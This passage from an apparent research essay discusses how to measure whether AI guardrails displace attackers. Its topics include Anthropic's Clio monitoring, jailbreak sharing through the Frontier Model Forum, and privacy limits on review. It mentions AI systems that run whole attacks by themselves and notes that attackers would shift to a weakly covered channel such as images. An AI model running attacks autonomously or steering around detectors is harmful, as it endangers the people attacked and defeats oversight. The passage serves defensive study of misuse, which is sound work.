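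Anthropic has also used Clio to monitor a new channel. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. The company used the results to improve its safeguards and act against accounts that broke its rules. Running a similar check before and after adding a guardrail would be a useful start on measuring displacement.

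Guru and colleagues classified attackers' actions using an existing catalog, which protects against inventing categories to fit the results. But the catalog doesn't cover ways of getting past a model's guardrails, and it has no category for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself, the behavior that Guru and colleagues consider most dangerous.

Companies have begun to exchange information about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director, Meserole (2026). The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information under an agreement covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The shared information can include jailbreaks, details of possible attackers and signs of an attack. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans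 to use the forum to share information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

Sharing a jailbreak helps other companies block it, but measuring displacement also requires comparable counts from each company and a way to recognize the same attacker on two services. Companies could compare scrambled versions of payment details or phone numbers to find matching accounts without exchanging full customer lists, but they would miss careful attackers who use different details for each account. They also couldn't track someone who switches to a model running on a private computer, so researchers would still need other evidence, such as logs that criminals leave exposed.

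Privacy restrictions limit what outside researchers can measure. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes companies' own traffic as the most accurate test of a detector, but says these restrictions made it infeasible to use. Creo and colleagues used public collections of chats instead, but outsiders still can't randomly choose which of a company's users get a guardrail.

Even inside a company, random human review means employees read the conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic lets only a small number of staff manually review conversations flagged for breaking its rules. It also excludes certain accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organizations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. A company could ask users to volunteer for review, but few attackers would agree. It could instead remove names and show reviewers only short extracts, but some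 attacks are recognizable only from the whole conversation.

Companies also have good reasons to keep some results secret. If a company published that its detector catches 95% of text attacks and 4% of image attacks, attackers would know to use images. The company could give the full data to an independent auditor and publish only the displaced share, or wait to publish until it had fixed the weak channel. Publishing the share could still embarrass a company whose guardrail had mostly sent attackers elsewhere, so companies may be more willing to publish good results than bad ones. Registering the study with the auditor before the rollout would make it harder to hide a bad result.
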